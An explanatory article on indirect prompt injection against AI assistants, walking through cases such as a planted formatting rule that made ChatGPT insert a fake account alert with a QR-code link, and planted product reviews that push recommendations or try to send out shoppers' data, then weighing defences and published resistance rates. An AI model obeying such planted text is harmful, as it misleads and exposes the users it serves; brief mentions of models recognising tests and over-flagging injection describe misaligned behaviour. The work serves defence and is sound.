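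Copying a prompt takes more effort than clicking a button, and the text has at least appeared on the user's screen. But the attack doesn't depend on a flaw that a company could patch, because an assistant has to accept text that its user pastes and can't tell who wrote it.

An attacker can hide instructions in a long prompt, such as one shared for writing cover letters, because few people will read every line. Microsoft suggests looking for phrases such as "always" and "from now on", which can change how the assistant behaves later. Any web address in the prompt is also worth checking, because the assistant may open it and read more instructions there.

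### The fake alert in a ChatGPT summary

In the remaining case, the user clicks a link that the assistant displays. Permiso demonstrated this with ChatGPhish, the May 2026 attack in which text planted on a page made ChatGPT add a fake account warning to its summary.

The planted text was written as a formatting rule requiring every answer to contain a summary followed by an "Account" section. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, then copied the "Account" section from the planted text. Users saw a notice that someone had added a new device to their account, a Chrome browser on Linux in Pristina, with a link to click.

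This design is effective because the accurate part makes the harmful part more believable. The warning appeared in ChatGPT's usual typeface, and nothing marked the link as coming from the page. On a second test page, an article about Kosovo, the planted text used the heading "Additional Resources" instead, which would look even more natural under a summary.

Putting the link in a QR code avoids several protections. A user who distrusts a link can hover over it to see where it leads, and a password manager won't offer a saved password on the wrong site. Neither protection helps when the user scans the code with a phone, because the address never appears on the computer. The phone may show the address briefly, but often in shortened form on a small screen.

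Permiso stresses that the problem isn't in Firefox, which only passed the page to ChatGPT. Its researchers had earlier produced a similar effect with emails that Copilot summarised. A web page can reach the assistant without the checks that spam filters and link scanners apply to email. The timeline in Permiso's post ends on 29 May and lists no fix.

The demonstration didn't involve any users, so it is unclear how many would fall for the warning. Some would wonder why a summary of a software project included news about their account. An attacker also needs the victim to open the link and then give something away on the linked site.

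### Comparing chance with a targeted link

The following example illustrates the difference between coming across planted text by chance and receiving it from an attacker. Its figures combine rates from the survey by Khodayari and colleagues with an invented response rate.

At a rate of 8 planted instructions per million pages, an assistant summarising 1,000 random pages would encounter 0.008 on average. If the model follows 3.9% of those it reads, it would follow about 0.0003 per 1,000 pages, or roughly one for every three million pages.

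Suppose an attacker plants an instruction on a page and sends the link to 10,000 people, of whom 2% paste it into an assistant and ask for a summary. The assistants would read the instruction 200 times and, at the same 3.9% rate, follow it about 8 times. People would have to summarise 25 million random pages for their assistants to encounter planted text 200 times by chance.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

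| Change to the example | Readings | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 7.8 |
| Only 0.2% of people paste the link | 20 | 0.8 |
| A quarter of the assistants never open the page, as in the earbuds test | 150 | 5.9 |
| The assistants read a browser snapshot, with a 1.1% rate | 200 | 2.2 |
| The attacker refines the wording and reaches 31% | 200 | 62 |

The 31% is Claude Sonnet 5's rate in *BrowseSafe++*, where attackers had up to 64 attempts per task. An attacker who sends everyone the same page doesn't get 64 attempts on each victim, but can practise on their own account first.

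That practice matters because the 200 readings aren't independent. The 3.9% is an average over many models and instructions, whereas a real campaign would use one instruction, perhaps against people who mostly use the same assistant. That instruction might work nearly every time or not at all, as happened with Mistral and its rivals on the earbuds. A careful attacker would test the instruction privately and send the link only once it worked.

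However, email filters may stop the link, and the company behind the assistant may block the page after the first complaints. A finished product can also have defences that the bare models in the survey lacked, which may be why ChatGPT leaked nothing in Rahman and Kim's trials.

The 2% is the least well supported number. Microsoft did not count clicks on the buttons, and the security companies published demonstrations rather than studies of how people respond. Figures for ordinary phishing emails would be a rough guide at best. Pasting an address into an assistant takes more effort than clicking a link, while a "Summarize with AI" button offers something the reader already wants. A message that appears to come from a colleague would presumably persuade more people than either.

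An assistant that follows a planted instruction also doesn't always cause harm. If the planted text produced a fake alert like Permiso's, and one in four users who saw it clicked, the 8 successes would lead to 2 visits to the attacker's site and even fewer stolen passwords.

A link that fills in a prompt and submits it automatically removes most of these obstacles. The 3.9% no longer applies, because the prompt arrives as the user's own request rather than in planted text. If 2% of 10,000 people clicked such a link and the prompt worked reliably, the attacker would reach nearly 200 people instead of 8. Requiring the user to press Enter would reduce that number by however many people read the prompt and decide not to send it.

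## A shopping assistant that summarises reviews: what each defence stops

A shop can keep reviews out of its chatbot's stored knowledge, for instance by using a tool like UGCBuster to find them. But an assistant that summarises reviews has to read this text from strangers, so its developer needs defences that still work once a planted instruction is in the model's context.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, works through ten applications that face this problem, including a product recommender. The paper dates from June 2025, but its designs don't depend on any particular model.

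### The recommender and its attackers

A shopper names a type of product, such as a toaster. The assistant searches one online store for toasters, reads the reviews and gives a balanced overview of each product's benefits and downsides. It can't buy anything, and the paper calls it "not even an agent".

The main attacker is someone who posts a review to push a product up the ranking or discredit its rivals. The paper also considers a user who gets the assistant to produce something embarrassing and shares a screenshot. That harms the company's reputation but doesn't mislead other shoppers.

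The simplest design puts all the reviews into one prompt with an instruction to list the pros and cons. It takes no effort from the shopper, but an attacker can manipulate the whole answer with a single review.

Another design makes the assistant cite a passage from the reviews for every pro and con. Shoppers then have to read the citations and perhaps count them, because a complaint may come from one review or fifty. Citations can show why the assistant praised a toaster, but not why it left another one out, so an attack that discredits a rival could go unnoticed. Attackers can also study which passages the assistant cites and write new reviews that resemble them.

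The most secure of the three designs uses a separate model call for each review and then combines the results. It adapts map-reduce, a method of splitting a large computation into many small ones.

The paper also rates the risk from a customer-service chatbot's stored knowledge as low, assuming that this knowledge excludes product reviews. Kaya and colleagues' test of real shops showed that this assumption can fail, so developers should check it.

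### One planted review among 200

Suppose Toaster A has 200 reviews, one of them written by a company selling Toaster B. That review could contain a command to recommend Toaster B, a command to send the shopper's details to an outside address, or a false claim that Toaster A caught fire. The table shows how well seven defences would work against each.

| Defence | Command to recommend Toaster B | Command to send out data | False report of a fire |
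|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation by the store | Often stops it | Often stops it | Sometimes stops it |
| Removing hidden text | Stops it only if hidden | Stops it only if hidden | No effect |
| Labelling reviews as untrusted | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | No effect |
| A detector or a specially trained model | Usually stops it | Usually stops it | Little effect |
| Scoring each review separately | Limits it to one score | Stops it | Limits it to one score |
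| Limits on tools | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Asking the user to confirm | Little effect | Stops it if the user notices | No effect |

#### Moderation and hidden text

A moderator who sees a sentence addressed to AI assistants will probably reject the review, but a command phrased as a customer's tip or a safety notice is harder to catch. Stores can also detect some false reviews, because they know which accounts bought the toaster and can notice twenty similar reviews arriving in an hour. Moderation takes staff time, delays publication and blocks some honest reviews. The assistant's developer may have no control over it, since another company may run the store.

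Removing hidden text takes fewer resources, but it would give little protection here because the attacker can write the command in visible text. It could also discard parts of genuine reviews, such as the end of a long one that appears only after a click on "read more".

#### Labels, detectors and training

The assistant's software can put the reviews in a tool message or wrap them in tags that mark them as data. This takes almost no effort, but in Kaya and colleagues' experiments tags helped some models and made others easier to fool. All 200 reviews would also have the same label, so the label wouldn't help the model tell the planted review from the rest.

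A detector checks each review for signs of an attack before the main model reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that detectors make attacks harder, since the attacker has to fool two systems, but they point out that a detector isn't guaranteed to catch every attack.

Detectors also flag harmless text by mistake. Suppose one catches 95% of planted commands and wrongly flags 1% of genuine reviews. It would probably catch the planted review of Toaster A, but it would also discard about two of the 199 genuine ones. If only one toaster in 1,000 has a planted review, the detector would discard about 2,000 genuine reviews for each planted one.

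The detector's errors probably wouldn't be random, so losing even 1% of reviews could matter. A detector that looks for instructions is more likely to flag some of the most useful reviews, such as those telling other customers to unplug the toaster before cleaning it or to ignore a mistake in the manual.

A model trained to resist planted instructions needs no extra work from the shop, but it can become too suspicious. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October system card, 鲍 mentions that the company's models sometimes mistook obstacles in its tests for prompt injection.

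With any of these defences, the 200 reviews can still share one context. If a command gets through, the attacker can control the whole answer.

### Scoring each review separately

In the map-reduce design, the software gives a model one review at a time and asks for a score from 1 to 5. That model has no tools and can't see the other reviews. The software accepts only a whole number from 1 to 5 and rejects anything else, so a command in the review can change the score but can't pass any words to the next step. Ordinary code then calculates the average, m:

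m = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₀₀) / 200

Here sᵢ is the score for review i. The largest change one review can make is from 1 to 5, or 4 points, so one planted review can move the average by at most

4 / 200 = 0.02

and k planted reviews can move it by at most 4k / 200 = 0.02k.

Suppose Toaster A's genuine reviews average 4.2. If one of its 200 reviews is planted with a score of 1, the average falls to 4.184, which most sites would still display as 4.2. To get it below 4.0, the attacker would need 13 such reviews among the 200.

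Raising a product's average takes more five-star reviews when the average is already fairly high. If Toaster B averages 3.9, its maker would need 55 five-star reviews out of 200 to reach 4.2. An attacker who wants to win the comparison would therefore do better to lower the rival's average.

The limit is weaker for products with few reviews. With ten reviews, a single one can move the average by 0.4. The limit also applies only to the score, not the ranking, so one planted review could swap two toasters whose scores are 0.01 apart. The assistant could handle this by reporting a tie whenever the gap is that small.

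#### What separation costs

Scoring each review separately takes 200 model calls instead of one. If the instructions take 150 tokens and an average review takes 100, a single prompt needs 20,150 tokens and separate calls need 50,000, about two and a half times as many. But the store can save each score and reuse it for every later shopper.

Scoring reviews in batches to save money would weaken the protection, because a planted review could then dictate the score of every review in its batch. With b reviews per call, one planted review can move the average by up to 0.02b, or 0.4 in batches of 20.

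The software also has to take the boundaries between reviews from the store's database. If it used a model to split a long page into reviews, an attacker could write one review that looked like ten. The design relies on the database being accurate, so it wouldn't help against a hijacked plugin that can alter the store's records.

The larger drawback is that the shopper learns less, because an average doesn't show that the toaster's lever tends to jam after a year. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a fixed set of categories, such as "good price" and "easy to use", with a separate result for each. Shoppers who know little about toasters may not think of the right categories, so a model could propose them. It should do so before it reads any reviews, because a planted review could influence the list.

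Two of the paper's other applications suggest ways to recover some detail. In the CV-screening assistant, a model writes a sentence with blanks before anyone opens the CVs, and a program fills in the numbers. A shopping assistant could do the same with a sentence comparing how evenly two toasters brown bread. In the chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the software shows the relevant passages of the leaflet directly to the user. A shopping assistant could do this with passages from reviews, so that a planted command would appear as a strange quotation. The software would have to keep those passages out of the model's context when the shopper asks a follow-up question, or the command could work in the next reply, as it did in Tenable's attack on ChatGPT.

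#### Why false reviews still count

With separation, a planted command has no more power than an ordinary review. It can at most give its own review a score of 1 or 5, which the attacker could also get by writing a bad or good review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same point about categories, since a dishonest customer can claim that a product is cheap, attractive and easy to use.

The false report of a fire therefore counts in full, as one score of 1. The formula also cannot detect that one person wrote 13 of the reviews. Language models have made it easy to write 13 reviews that sound different, so the attacker's main difficulty is getting 13 accounts past the store's checks. Separate scoring determines how much damage k reviews can do, but how large k can be depends on moderation.

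The same limit applies to honest warnings. If Toaster A really did catch fire in one customer's kitchen, that customer's review still moves the average by no more than 0.02. A good assistant would list reports of danger separately. A false report would then have more influence than any other review, which is a reason for someone at the store to check these reports first.

### Limits on tools and requests for confirmation

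The assistant needs to search a store and read reviews. If it can't open other URLs, send messages or see the shopper's home address, an injected command to send out that address fails even if the model tries to follow it. These limits don't get in the way of the assistant's work as long as it only gives recommendations.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same principle to an assistant's output. After reading untrusted text, the assistant shouldn't be able to produce anything that leaks data, such as a link containing private information, or that misleads another AI system. A developer could enforce this by having ordinary code add the links to product pages, so the model never writes a link.

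Many companies will want the assistant to buy the toaster too. One option is the paper's plan-then-execute pattern, in which the model fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted text. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. A planted instruction in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a second email, but it can change what the email says. A shopping assistant could commit to reading the reviews, choosing one toaster under £50 and putting it in the basket. A planted review couldn't add a second purchase or raise the price limit, but it could influence which toaster the assistant chose.

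Asking the user to confirm the purchase, one of the remedies Brave proposed for agentic browsers, wouldn't solve this. The shopper sees a request to buy Toaster B for £39, which looks like what they asked for, and can't tell from it that a planted review produced the choice. Confirmation works better against a request to send a home address to an unfamiliar website, because shoppers can recognise that they never wanted this.

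Users also tire of frequent requests, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research showing that non-experts tend to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. Someone who asks an assistant to choose a toaster is probably inclined to accept its choice.

### How well current models resist

The Decoder describes the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of Claude Opus 5, which was released in July. No attack succeeded against a browser agent using Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8.

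OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 96.23% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table shows OpenAI's figures converted to attack success rates. It also includes a Google model listed in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a public ranking based on an outside benchmark.

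| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser-agent test | Successes across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | Success after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red test | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-Red test | Average per query | 2.87% |
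| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI's GPT-Red test | Average per query | 4.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI, May 2026 | Overall rate | 29.6% |

The rates come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the companies. On LivePI, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 10.7% and GPT-5.3-Codex had 27.2%. Both models are older than the Claude and GPT models in the table, so Google's figure may look worse partly because it is older and comes from a harder test.

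Astra has the best result of OpenAI's models, but ordinary ChatGPT users didn't get it when GPT-6 arrived in October. 鲍 reports that paying users got Sol and free users got Luna. GPT-6 Luna's rate of 4.20% is higher than the 2.94% that TechRepublic gives for GPT-5.6 Luna. If OpenAI used the same test for both, the free model became slightly easier to attack.

#### Why the number of attempts matters

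An attacker with a test account can keep rewriting a review until it works. If each attempt succeeded with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 15 attempts, the rate comes to 3% for Astra, 35% for GPT-6 Sol and 47% for GPT-6 Luna. A low rate per query can therefore be much less reassuring than a similar rate over 15 attempts.

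Real attempts aren't independent, however. VentureBeat reported in February that when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested operating a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The formula would predict 98% after 20 attempts. Some test cases were evidently much harder to attack than others, so the formula can overestimate how quickly repeated attempts succeed. An attacker who learns from each failure could have the opposite effect, because later attempts would be more likely to succeed.

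VentureBeat's figures also show how much the setting matters. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. In the graphical test, Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the attacker's final success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is useful but still better than even odds for the attacker. These figures are for Opus 4.6, which is now an old model.

Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but the true rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3% (the 95% upper bound by the rule of three). The result therefore can't show that Opus 5 has solved prompt injection in browsers, as The Decoder suggested it may have.

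OpenAI's test has a different limitation, because the company used GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training and continued this approach with Astra. A high score against GPT-Red therefore partly reflects practice against the same kind of attacker. Gray Swan's test is more informative in this respect because it comes from outside the two companies.

These tests also differ somewhat from the toaster review. OpenAI's indirect attacks try to make an agent do something the user didn't ask for. A review that persuades the assistant to prefer Toaster B stays within the shopper's request for a recommendation.

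Both companies released newer models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but newer models aren't always more robust. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models after seeing them become less resistant to jailbreaks. Jailbreaking is a separate problem, but resistance to planted instructions could also fall between versions. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to interpret.

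### What OpenAI's link policy would stop

OpenAI's January rule checks addresses against those its crawler has found in public. Blockchain News calls the mechanism Safe Url and reports that, besides ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it covers page visits in the Atlas browser, searches by OpenAI's Deep Research tool, and apps that run inside ChatGPT. When an action would send information out unexpectedly, OpenAI either shows the user exactly what it would send and asks them to agree, or blocks the action.

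If a planted review led the assistant to add the shopper's home address to a link, the crawler wouldn't have seen that link before, so the shopper would get a warning showing their own address. That warning is much easier to judge than a general question about whether to open a website.

The policy would allow a link to Toaster B's ordinary product page, because that page is public and the link contains nothing private. The policy is designed to protect data, so it doesn't stop a biased recommendation.

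### Layered defences or restricted access

OpenAI calls its general approach to safety "defense in depth". *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, lists the layers as training, isolated environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. That post is about AI risk in general, but OpenAI treats planted instructions similarly. It trains the model to ignore them, checks links in case the training fails, and asks the user before sending out sensitive information. On this view, no single layer has to be perfect, because an attack has to get through all of them.

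Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this isn't enough for an agent with powerful tools. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be "impossible" for that text to trigger a harmful action. Better training and detection may help, but they consider such improvements brittle and doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers had spent more than a decade trying to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling a model.

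The two sides partly agree. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want developers to combine several designs and add confirmation and other good practices. OpenAI also restricts access, most strictly in Lockdown Mode. The two sides disagree about whether a capable agent can be safe enough when some of its protection depends on a model making the right decision.

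Much of this depends on whether the layers fail separately. Suppose the store's moderators miss half of all planted commands, a detector misses 10%, and the model follows 2% of those it reads. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001

or once in 1,000 attempts. But the same wording might fool all three. A command that reads like a sincere safety warning could get past a moderator and a detector for the same reason that it persuades the model. In the worst case, every command that would fool the model also gets past the other two, and the overall rate is 2%. If 10,000 shoppers ask about Toaster A, that is the difference between 10 misled shoppers and 200.

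Supporters of layered defences can reply that even 200 misled shoppers may be acceptable if the harm is buying a mediocre toaster. People accept payment card fraud because banks keep it low and refund most victims. The argument is weaker for an agent with access to someone's email, because one successful attack could permanently expose years of messages.

Restricting access makes an agent less useful, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge, because their designs deliberately prevent it from doing arbitrary tasks. A single assistant that reads reviews, compares them with old receipts in the user's email and orders a replacement would need to do much of what those designs rule out. For someone who wants such an assistant, layered defences may be the only protection available, so the improvement from 5.5% to 2.0% in Gray Swan's test is valuable.

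Restriction is clearly the better choice for the recommender. It doesn't need the shopper's email or payment card, so removing them loses nothing, and separate scoring limits how much a planted review can change the recommendation. The choice becomes harder if the store adds a button that lets the assistant buy its top recommendation. In the safest version, the scoring system would choose the toaster, ordinary code would take the payment, and no model that has read a review could change the choice or the payment.
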